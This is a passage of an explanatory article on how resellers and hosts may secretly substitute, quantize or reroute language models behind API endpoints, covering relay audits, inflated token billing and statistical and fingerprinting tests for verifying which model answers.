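The CISPA audit left 14 of its 17 services untested and did not check what customers paid for each request. In November 2026 Wu and colleagues reported on 20 relays from a different part of the market. These relays had English-language websites, accepted credit cards or PayPal, and sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more.

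For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's accuracy with the official endpoint's. The test flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. A link between low prices and poor answers is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not choose the relays at random, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference. Some relays were far less accurate than the official endpoint. One answered 40.9% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, against 100% for Anthropic's endpoint.

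The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six relays failed both times, but the verdict changed for seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model. One relay that charged the official price for GPT-6 Astra had matched OpenAI in the first round but fell 24.8 points behind in the second. Some of its answers implied that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others to the same question were correct. This pattern would fit a relay sending some of its traffic to an older model.

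Besides accuracy, the researchers checked whether relays respected bans on tool use. A language model can ask the customer's software to run a tool, such as a web search or a program, and the customer can forbid this in the request. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round despite a ban. One relay accounted for 24 of the 30 calls, and none occurred in the second round. The tool was a harmless placeholder that the researchers never ran, but a programming agent that runs such calls automatically could take an action its owner had forbidden. The researchers also screened 3,332 answers to programming and setup requests for malicious additions and confirmed none.

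Billing was a more lasting problem. For one short question to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's endpoint counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported over 4,400. Most of the tokens those relays reported were cached tokens, which the server has processed before and normally bills at a lower rate. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens on identical requests. At all six relays where the researchers could read account balances, the charge matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of the six had reported a large surplus, so its customers paid for the extra tokens.

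A relay can therefore advertise a low price per token and recover the money by counting more tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, that relay's 4,418 tokens would cost as much as 616 ordinary ones, or 17 times the official input charge for the question. The effect would be much smaller for a long document, because the extra tokens would be a smaller share of the total.

The extra tokens may also explain some of the poor answers. A surplus of about 4,200 tokens would fit a hidden system prompt added to every request, and all five relays with large surpluses failed the accuracy test in both rounds. Hidden instructions alone can greatly reduce accuracy. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly under an instruction that told it when to refuse, and 20 of 40 after the researchers removed it. Wu and colleagues do not accuse any relay of substitution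 because a relay can fail badly while still forwarding every request to the model it advertises.

### Bugs, announced rerouting and safety fallbacks

When a hosted model suddenly seems worse, users often suspect that the company has secretly replaced or weakened it. Bugs can produce the same symptoms, and some companies switch models openly.

In September 2025, Anthropic attributed degraded answers, which users had begun to complain about in early August, to three overlapping bugs, including the misrouted requests and mismatched arithmetic described earlier. Each bug affected different platforms at different rates, as InfoQ (2025) reported, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check this assurance, and it does not cover reductions made for other reasons, such as the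 lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026.

DeepSeek announced a rerouting plan in advance but dropped the most controversial part. When it launched V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 14 September it would send all requests for its larger V4 Pro model to V4.1 Flash and charge the lower Flash price. It reversed the decision before the deadline, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). In its change log, DeepSeek attributes the reversal to user demand and confirms that V4 Pro remained available. The original launch notice still contains the abandoned plan, so a customer who reads only that page would wrongly think that V4.1 Flash answers V4 Pro requests.

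DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and an experimental version that could process images, and it now sends requests for either to V4.1 Flash. In October it also replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-flash" with an updated version.

The V4 Pro plan showed why users disagree about announced rerouting. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), written before the reversal, acknowledged that customers would save money, their software would keep working, and DeepSeek had warned them by email. But it objected that companies that had tested their products on V4 Pro would have to use a different model within four days. A maker of education software said it had to review the safety of its content again after every change of model. DeepSeek's tests showed that the new model was better overall, but it could still be worse at a particular customer's task. If DeepSeek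 had returned an error for the retired name, customers would have had to choose a replacement themselves, and their service would have been interrupted.

Anthropic's Claude Fable models switch for safety reasons. Automated classifiers check each request, and when they detect a risky subject, a less capable model may answer instead. When Fable 5 launched, the fallback was Opus 4.8, and Constellation Research reported some backlash from users. Anthropic later began sending biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and kept Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Opus 5 can give less help to someone planning to misuse biology. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can also hand over to Opus 4.8 on risky cybersecurity requests, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

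Anthropic's apps show the user a notice of the switch and the name of the model that answered. Developers who use the company's endpoint get a refusal by default. They can instead ask Anthropic to retry blocked requests automatically on Opus 4.8, and the reply then records the change. The switch can still surprise users, because the classifiers also examine files and search results, so text written by someone else may trigger it.

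Disclosure has not solved every problem for evaluators. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered their questions. If Opus answers 5% of the questions in a benchmark, the total score reflects the abilities of both models. Evaluators who keep the labels can score each model's answers separately, which is impossible from the total alone.

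### The dispute over lower precision

Hosts of open-weight models can reasonably argue that lowering precision is ordinary engineering. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and this often limits its speed. Storing each weight in half as many bits halves the data it has to read, so the same machine can serve answers faster and more cheaply. Developers do this too. In 2025 OpenAI published its gpt-oss models with most of their weights already compressed to about 4 bits, so a host that runs them at that precision is following the developer's choice. The loss of quality is often small, and many customers would accept it for a lower price.

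Users reply that they can only accept a trade-off they know about. Two hosts may list the same model at different prices because one runs it at half the precision, and a buyer who does not know this will mistake the cheaper offer for a better deal. A small average loss in accuracy can hide a larger one on long calculations, where one wrong token may spoil everything after it. Researchers also object because they need to record the precision so that others can repeat their work.

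Quantizing a model doesn't by itself make its name false, but a host knows what precision it uses and can easily publish it, so failing to disclose it is hard to defend.

### How common secret swaps are among official providers

Nobody knows how often developers secretly swap models on their own endpoints. The CISPA audit and the relay study both used the official endpoint as the reference, so if a developer had quietly substituted a cheaper model there, the researchers would have treated its answers as genuine. There is better evidence about companies that host other developers' open-weight models. A 2024 audit of Llama endpoints found that 11 of 31 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights, though such a difference does not show whether the host acted deliberately.

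The public record of incidents is not a reliable guide either. The bugs at Anthropic and the rerouting at DeepSeek are well documented because the companies described them. A company that says nothing about its faults may therefore look more reliable than it is, compared with one that investigates them and publishes the results.

Partial swaps would be especially hard to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated a seller that replaced a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra answers with ones from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their test missed the substitution 96% of the time.

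## Statistical tests that compare an endpoint with a reference model

A two-sample test uses more of each answer's text than a benchmark score, which records only whether the answer was right. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference model, which is either a copy of the genuine model or a trusted source of it, and tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The auditor needs neither the right answers nor the seller's cooperation.

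The auditor starts by assuming that the endpoint serves the reference model. Under that assumption, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, the auditor flags the endpoint. That level is also the false-alarm rate, so a test at the 5% level wrongly flags about one in 20 endpoints that serve the reference model. The power of a test is the probability that it flags an endpoint that serves a different model.

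### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models. Their test works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts. In the main experiments, these were 100-character snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers to each prompt from the reference model and ten from the endpoint, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens.
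3. Software compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the kernel, *k*, a measure of similarity.
4. The software averages the kernel over pairs within each set and over pairs that take one answer from each set.
5. It combines the averages into one number, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and compares this number with a threshold.

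If *x* and *x′* are two answers from the reference model, *y* and *y′* are two from the endpoint, and E means the average, then

MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x′*) + E *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 E *k*(*x*, *y*).

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and every answer is one token long. The reference model answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the endpoint answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and two endpoint answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An answer from each matches with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The discrepancy is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the endpoint gave the two answers in the same proportions as the reference model, the discrepancy would be zero.

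With only ten answers per prompt, two samples from the same model will also differ a little. A permutation test estimates how much difference to expect from chance. The software pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recomputes the discrepancy, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If four of the shuffled discrepancies are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.004.

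A kernel that counted only identical answers could in principle detect any difference, but a small sample of 50-token answers may contain no two that are identical. Counting the positions where two answers have the same token gives more evidence from a small sample. However, the average then depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so the test would miss a model that matched those frequencies but combined the tokens differently.

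In simulations with five open-weight models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. Many endpoints return text without showing how it divides into tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which weakens the test. In character-level comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, the test always detected a 4-bit version and models from other developers. It detected the 70B version 75% of the time and an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

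In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. They counted an endpoint as failing only if its answers differed from those produced by Meta's weights at full precision and also from those produced at 16 bits. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Gao's co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses. No provider learned of the results before publication.

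The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. This doesn't mean that Perplexity served another company's model. In the paper's sample answers, Perplexity's endpoint gave nearly the same continuation several times, while Meta's weights gave varied ones. The genuine weights could produce this pattern at a temperature lower than the 1 that the researchers requested. The tests were also run more than two years ago, so they don't show how those companies run their endpoints now.

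### Ranking each answer

A provider could watch for unusual behaviour such as sending the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The auditor makes up for this by collecting many answers from a local copy of the model.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score all 101. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least probable, and the auditor records the rank of the token that actually appears. The answer's score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. For example, an answer with three tokens ranked 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or about 0.46. A high score means that the answer is unusual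 for the local copy.

The auditor then ranks the endpoint's answer by the fraction of the 100 local answers that score lower, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local ones and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the ranks over 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a different model that often chooses tokens to which the local copy assigns low probability, the ranks will cluster near 1.

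The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread. If *r*<sub>(1)</sub> to *r*<sub>(*n*)</sub> are the ranks in increasing order, the statistic is

1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub>]².

The *i*th rank would fall at (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) if the ranks were evenly spaced. The auditor rejects the endpoint if the total is large.

This method needs fewer requests to the endpoint, but the auditor must have the genuine weights, hardware to run them, and the same sampling settings as the endpoint. For each audit, the auditor generates 10,000 answers locally. Zhu and colleagues used a single graphics card for models of up to 11 billion weights, but a model with hundreds of billions would need far more hardware. The test cannot check a closed model, because the auditor doesn't have its weights. The auditor must instead compare the endpoint's text with text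 from the developer's own endpoint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test of this kind that uses only five prompts, each with a limited set of possible answers.

The rank-based test is also less sensitive than MMD to trivial formatting differences. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in every trial and the rank-based test in 19% of trials. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they put the space back, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

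### How a provider can escape detection

Cai and colleagues compared several kinds of test and found that a provider can often escape detection by quantizing the model, randomly mixing in substitute answers, or recognising the audit.

Quantization is hard to detect because a model at 8 bits gives nearly the same probabilities as the original. In Cai and colleagues' evaluation, a classifier trained to tell models apart by their writing failed to identify quantized ones. Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank-based test's power over substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than MMD's in every case. Against 8-bit versions of two of them, it was 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. Against hidden instructions meant to remove a model's refusals, the averages were at least 0.86.

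To make an audit harder to recognise, Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. These prompts hide the audit better than Wikipedia snippets repeated ten times, but they did not test them against a provider that knew the method. Such a provider could run the genuine model whenever it expected the substitute's answer to stand out.

### When only some answers are swapped

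Random mixing deserves separate treatment because it is possible to calculate how many requests an auditor needs. Suppose a provider swaps a share *e* of its answers, and a swapped answer betrays itself with probability *q*, for example by containing a word that the genuine model would almost never use. Each request then exposes the provider with probability *eq*. The chance that *n* requests all fail to do so is

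(1 − *eq*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ exp(−*eqn*).

To keep the chance of missing the substitution below *d*, the auditor needs about

*n* = ln(1/*d*)/(*eq*)

requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, derive this formula and the conditions under which it holds. If a provider swaps 10% of answers, a fifth of the swapped answers betray themselves, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing them, then *n* = ln(20)/(0.1 × 0.2), or about 150 requests. If the provider swaps only 1%, the auditor needs about 1,500.

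The formula assumes that the genuine model almost never shows the same sign. If it does so in 1% of its answers, an honest endpoint would show the sign at least once in 150 requests with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>150</sup>, or about 78%. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor needs a sign that appears in no more than about one in 3,000 genuine answers.

If no sign is that rare, the auditor has to test whether one appears more often than expected, which takes many more requests. Suppose a sign appears in 5% of genuine answers and 20% of swapped ones. If 10% of answers are swapped, the overall rate rises from 5% to 6.5%. Detecting this with a 5% risk each of false positives and false negatives takes about 2,600 requests. If 1% are swapped, it takes about 230,000, because the number now grows with 1/*e*² instead of 1/*e*. A provider can therefore make an audit impractical by swapping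 very few answers, although it then saves little money.

IRIS, a test that Zhang, Zhang and Qin published in July 2026, prompts the endpoint for random numbers or strings of digits. Language models are poor at producing randomness, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits or avoiding repeats. Software turns each answer into 179 measurements, and a classifier trained on answers from known models uses them to estimate how likely the answer is to have come from the genuine model. The classifier can also suggest which known model was substituted.

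Before contacting the suspect endpoint, the auditor runs a small pilot on known models to measure how quickly evidence accumulates, then uses the result to set the number of requests. On six related Qwen models, this planning raised the share of model pairs for which the audit met its accuracy target from 73% to 87%, with the same average number of requests.

The researchers also collected answers from 17 models through OpenRouter and mixed them to imitate dishonest providers. With 80 requests and 30% of answers swapped, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. If the substitute model was already known, IRIS also estimated the share of swapped answers to within about four percentage points. If it was unknown, IRIS still detected 78% of substitutions. These averages cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54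 because IRIS could not distinguish the two models well enough, often because they were closely related. Dishonest providers may well choose such pairs, because a smaller model from the same family is a natural substitute.

IRIS also compared different hosts of the same open-weight model and told them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to real differences in quantization and in the software that runs the calculations. If so, most of these hosts were serving the right model in different ways, and an auditor who used one host as the reference could wrongly accuse the others of substitution.

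### Tracking an endpoint over time

Log probabilities make a test much more sensitive because they show how likely each candidate token was, not just which token was drawn. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the leading candidates. They average each candidate's log probability over one set of requests and over a later set, then average the gaps between the two across candidates. Rounding and batching make the values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so they use a permutation test to determine how large a gap to expect from these fluctuations alone.

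The method can detect a change to a model as small as one step of further training on one example. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that the researchers could reach returned log probabilities. A provider can also block such cheap checks unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

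Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Some of the changes may have been harmless. In one case the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens' text changed, which suggests a small change in how the software converts tokens to text.

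*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that works without log probabilities. It uses the near-ties that caused one Qwen model to give two versions of Feynman's birthplace. At temperature 0, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a prompt with a near-tie sometimes produces one token and sometimes another. Even a small change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

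To find such prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five prompts, then collect three more per prompt each day. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is (1/4)<sup>5</sup>, about one in 1,000.

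Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. In January 2026, the company had begun sending requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model. A customer who had not read the changelog would have seen only the old name. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint. The method doesn't work on about a fifth of the 131 endpoints in a wider search, because they had no usable prompt.

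Tracking shows that something changed, but not whether it was the model, the system prompt or the hardware. It also can't show whether the endpoint ever served the claimed model. If the host has run a substitute from the start, the substitute becomes the baseline, and the endpoint will pass every check until the host changes or replaces the substitute. Tracking is therefore most useful after an auditor has compared the endpoint with a trusted reference. It then shows when the auditor needs to repeat that more expensive test.

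### Honest endpoints that fail

Frequent testing produces false accusations even when the test works as designed. Suppose an auditor runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate every day on 100 endpoints, all of them honest. It will flag

100 × 0.01 = 1 endpoint a day

on average, or 365 in a year. If the errors are independent, each endpoint has a 1 − 0.99<sup>365</sup>, or 97%, chance of at least one false alarm during the year. An auditor who published every failure would accuse about 97 of the 100 honest hosts.

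Repeating a failed test on fresh answers greatly reduces false alarms caused by chance. If the auditor accuses a host only after two failures in a row on the same day, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, and 100 honest endpoints would produce about four accusations a year. Repetition doesn't help when the failure has a lasting cause. For example, a host that adds a harmless system prompt to every request will fail each time.

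Honest hosts choose different default temperatures, cut off unlikely tokens at different points, and apply penalties that discourage repeated words, usually without documenting these settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test designed to tolerate this variety. It relies on the fact that a sampling setting shifts all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that are very unusual for the claimed model.

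The auditor runs each of the endpoint's answers through a local copy of the model. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. The software adds up the differences between each token's surprise and the surprise the model would expect at that point, then divides the total by its standard deviation. A typical genuine answer scores near 0. The software then finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores balance around 0, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3.

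The auditor generates answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, finds how high the count of high-scoring answers normally goes in each, and uses the highest of these values as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the software flags an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 answers score above 3.

Mei and colleagues tried this method on 26 endpoints that, based on the hosts' documentation and a short test, they judged to be serving the models they were supposed to serve. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then built partial substitutions from real answers. The next table shows how often the method detected these substitutions using 200 short answers from an endpoint supposedly serving Qwen3.8-27B.

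| Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts relative | 23% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 76% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the previous release come from one host. When the researchers took long answers from the same model on its developer's platform, the test caught at most 7% of substitutions, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. In most other cases, longer answers made detection easier. An audit cost less than $0.16 in requests and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

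Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank-based and MMD tests to the same set of honest configurations. With 200 requests, neither test caught any of the 10% substitutions. The adapted MMD test used only two answers per prompt, but a separate check with the usual ten gave the same result. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival test, but the result has a simple cause. A threshold high enough to pass every honest configuration is too high for a small substitution to exceed.

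The results therefore depend on which configurations the auditor accepts as honest. When the researchers removed the repetition penalties from their list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers. But a long list can let degradation go undetected. Theirs included 4-bit weights, so a host could secretly quantize the model that far and still count as honest. The auditor has to decide in advance whether the test should catch only substitution or degradation as well.

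Even this more tolerant test flagged an endpoint whose host openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares which tools a model calls, since a hidden prompt may change the wording of an answer without changing the choice of tool. On nine OpenRouter endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two, and Model Equality Testing one. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right, and a test that accepts more endpoints may be missing more substitutions.

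Extra input tokens, which five of the relays reported, can be a sign of a hidden prompt. The auditor can then ask the host for the prompt's text, add it to the reference model's prompts, and repeat the comparison before accusing anyone of swapping the model.

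## Identifying a model from its natural fingerprint

A two-sample test can show that an endpoint differs from the claimed model, but not which model is answering instead. An auditor can often identify that model by comparing the endpoint's answers with stored profiles of known models. These profiles capture natural fingerprints, which are patterns in a model's answers that training produces unintentionally. The auditor builds each profile by querying an endpoint that serves the model, so the method doesn't require the weights and also works for closed models.

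### Asking a model its name

Asking an endpoint which model it is gives an unreliable answer, even when nobody has tampered with the reply. A model cannot inspect its own weights, so it answers with the text that its training made most probable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that many models gave another model's name, usually because their developers had trained them on text from other models, most often OpenAI's. According to *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

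Some models do better. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. So even a truthful reply would not reveal that a seller had replaced a model with a cheaper one from the same family. A dishonest seller can also use a hidden instruction to tell the model which name to give.

### Questions built to tell models apart

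Wrong answers can still help identify a model if each model makes different mistakes. LLMmap, the tool that the CISPA researchers used in their audit of resellers, relies partly on this. It sends the model eight questions. Some ask the model about itself, some mix several languages in one sentence, and some request dangerous help, because models word their refusals differently. A small neural network then compares the answers with those of known models.

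Pasquini and colleagues trained a network to identify models from their answers, using answers given under many different system prompts and temperatures. It picked the right model version from 42 candidates 95% of the time. When they added a model's profile without retraining the network, accuracy for that model averaged 81%.

A provider can easily recognise such questions and treat them differently. The researchers simulated a provider that replaced replies containing a refusal or the model's name with another model's replies. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but accuracy recovered when the researchers switched to other kinds of question.

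### One-word answers

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses everyday requests instead, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Asked this 30 times, Qwen3-Max always answered 42. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. The method works as follows:

1. The auditor writes ten requests, for things like a number, a colour, an animal or a coin flip, in each of four languages. This makes 40 questions.
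2. To build a profile, the auditor puts each question to a trusted endpoint 30 times at temperature 1, with reasoning turned off, and counts the answers.
3. The auditor puts some or all of the questions to the suspect endpoint about 15 times each.
4. Software measures the distance between the two sets of answers to each question and averages the distances. The auditor accepts the claimed name if the average is below a threshold.

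The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the frequencies of an answer in the two sets and *m* is their average, the distance is

½ Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log<sub>2</sub>(*q*/*m*),

where each sum runs over all the answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For example, a model that always says 42 and a model that says 42 half the time and 37 half the time are 0.31 apart.

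Bruckner profiled 165 models through OpenRouter for $34.44, or $0.21 per model. With all 40 questions (about 600 requests), the method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts the same share of impostors. With eight questions (120 requests), the rate was 10.6%. An audit of 240 requests costs a few cents at most, but an auditor who relied on it alone would accuse many honest hosts.

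These figures come from comparing two halves of the same collection of answers. Matching a model across different hosts is harder. The chance that two sets of answers from the same model are closer together than sets from two different models fell from 97% to 88% when the same-model sets came from two hosts.

Bruckner's method checks whether a model matches its claimed name. When used to guess a model's family, it was right 59.5% of the time. The method in *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies the exact model much more reliably, using one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and "Name a villain". With forty answers, it picked the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time.

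The improvement comes largely from giving more weight to unusual answers. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in five of six earlier trials and another never did. Parikh adds 0.1 to every count, so an answer missing from a profile does not rule the model out. If the suspect endpoint returns "petrichor", this favours the first model by 5.1 to 0.1, or 51 to 1. The software multiplies these ratios across all the answers. On the same data, Bruckner's distance measure identified only 65% of models from 40 answers. A short system prompt reduced the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 16 percentage points.

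In October 2026 Parikh used the method to audit 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models, at a total cost of $7.20. Ninety-two matched the model they advertised. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The endpoint's responses identified the model as Gemma 4, which is weak evidence on its own, but the number of tokens billed for each message also matched what Gemma 4 would use.

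Another of the four mismatches was consistent with the claimed model running with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh could not explain the other two. One of those two came from Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2, so a mismatch doesn't prove a reseller has cheated.

Bruckner argues that a provider could not easily single out such ordinary questions. But Tian trained a simple classifier on several kinds of audit question, including requests for random numbers. It recognised 98% of the audit questions while flagging only 1% of real users' requests. An auditor therefore needs to keep changing the type of question as well as the wording.

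### Habits in choosing tools

Text-based methods are less useful for AI agents because some services return only the tool call, without the surrounding text. *AgentProv*, which researchers at CISPA published in August 2026, instead uses a model's preferences among tools that do the same job. For example, the auditor asks the model to schedule a meeting and offers several calendar tools in random order, with descriptions of equal length. The full test runs 20 such tasks 50 times each, for a total of 1,000 requests, and costs less than $1. A permutation test then compares how often the endpoint and a trusted reference choose each tool.

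AgentProv, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test each distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models, but AgentProv produces fewer false alarms when a host adds a hidden prompt. Five models each ran with three different system prompts and unchanged weights, so every rejection was an error. Model Equality Testing made 10 errors in 15 trials, the rank-based test made 8, and AgentProv made 1. Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models even when the system prompt was a single space. All five models had fewer than two billion weights, so the error rates may differ for the much larger models that most customers use.

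AgentProv is weaker against partial substitution. It no longer detected GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o when half the requests went to the genuine model.

### The surface on which a model's outputs lie

A more precise fingerprint comes from the way a model calculates its scores for the next token. The model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector (8,192 numbers in Llama 3 70B). Nearly all current models rescale this vector to a fixed length, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The final layer then multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix of weights to produce a score for each possible token (about 128,000 in Llama 3 70B). This multiplication stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this ellipse to identify the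 model.

Suppose, for example, that the hidden vector has only two numbers, *x* and *y*, with *x*² + *y*² = 1, and that the final layer doubles *x* and leaves *y* unchanged. The model's outputs, *u* and *w*, must then satisfy (*u*/2)² + *w*² = 1. The point (1.2, 0.8) satisfies this equation, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If another model's final layer triples *x* instead, its outputs must satisfy (*u*/3)² + *w*² = 1. The same point gives 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, so it can't have come from that model.

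These two ellipses touch at only two points, (0, 1) and (0, −1). In thousands of dimensions, an output is extremely unlikely to lie on two models' ellipses. The log probabilities from generating a single token are therefore enough to identify the model. In tests with four open-weight models, outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to the right model's ellipse than to any other. The method even distinguished Olmo 2 from a version saved slightly earlier in its training.

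Every known method of forging a closed model's signature requires an attacker to first work out the model's ellipse from its outputs. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, this takes about 34 million outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting them would cost over $16 million at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. The time to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the hidden vector's length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 64. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that the calculation would take thousands of years, though they cannot rule out a faster method.

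However, checking the signature requires the final layer's weights or the ellipse itself. Outsiders have neither for a closed model unless the developer shares the ellipse with someone they trust. Anyone can check an open-weight model, but a dishonest host also has the published weights and could use them to move a substitute model's outputs onto the right ellipse.

Few endpoints provide enough data for this check, which needs log probabilities for thousands of tokens. OpenAI's endpoint reported only 20 in 2025, and according to Finlayson and colleagues, no other major commercial provider then offered any. They also report that getting more took workarounds that worked for only a handful of models. Providers have a reason to withhold log probabilities, because these can reveal part of a model's weights.

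*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers publish only the order of the most probable tokens, as a signature of the model. It proves that finding weights to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. But it took a list of about 2,500 tokens to distinguish Olmo 3 8B from a version with further training. Quantizing a model, which lowers the precision of its weights, also changes the signature completely, so a host that quantizes openly would fail the check.

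### Relatives, outdated profiles and imitations

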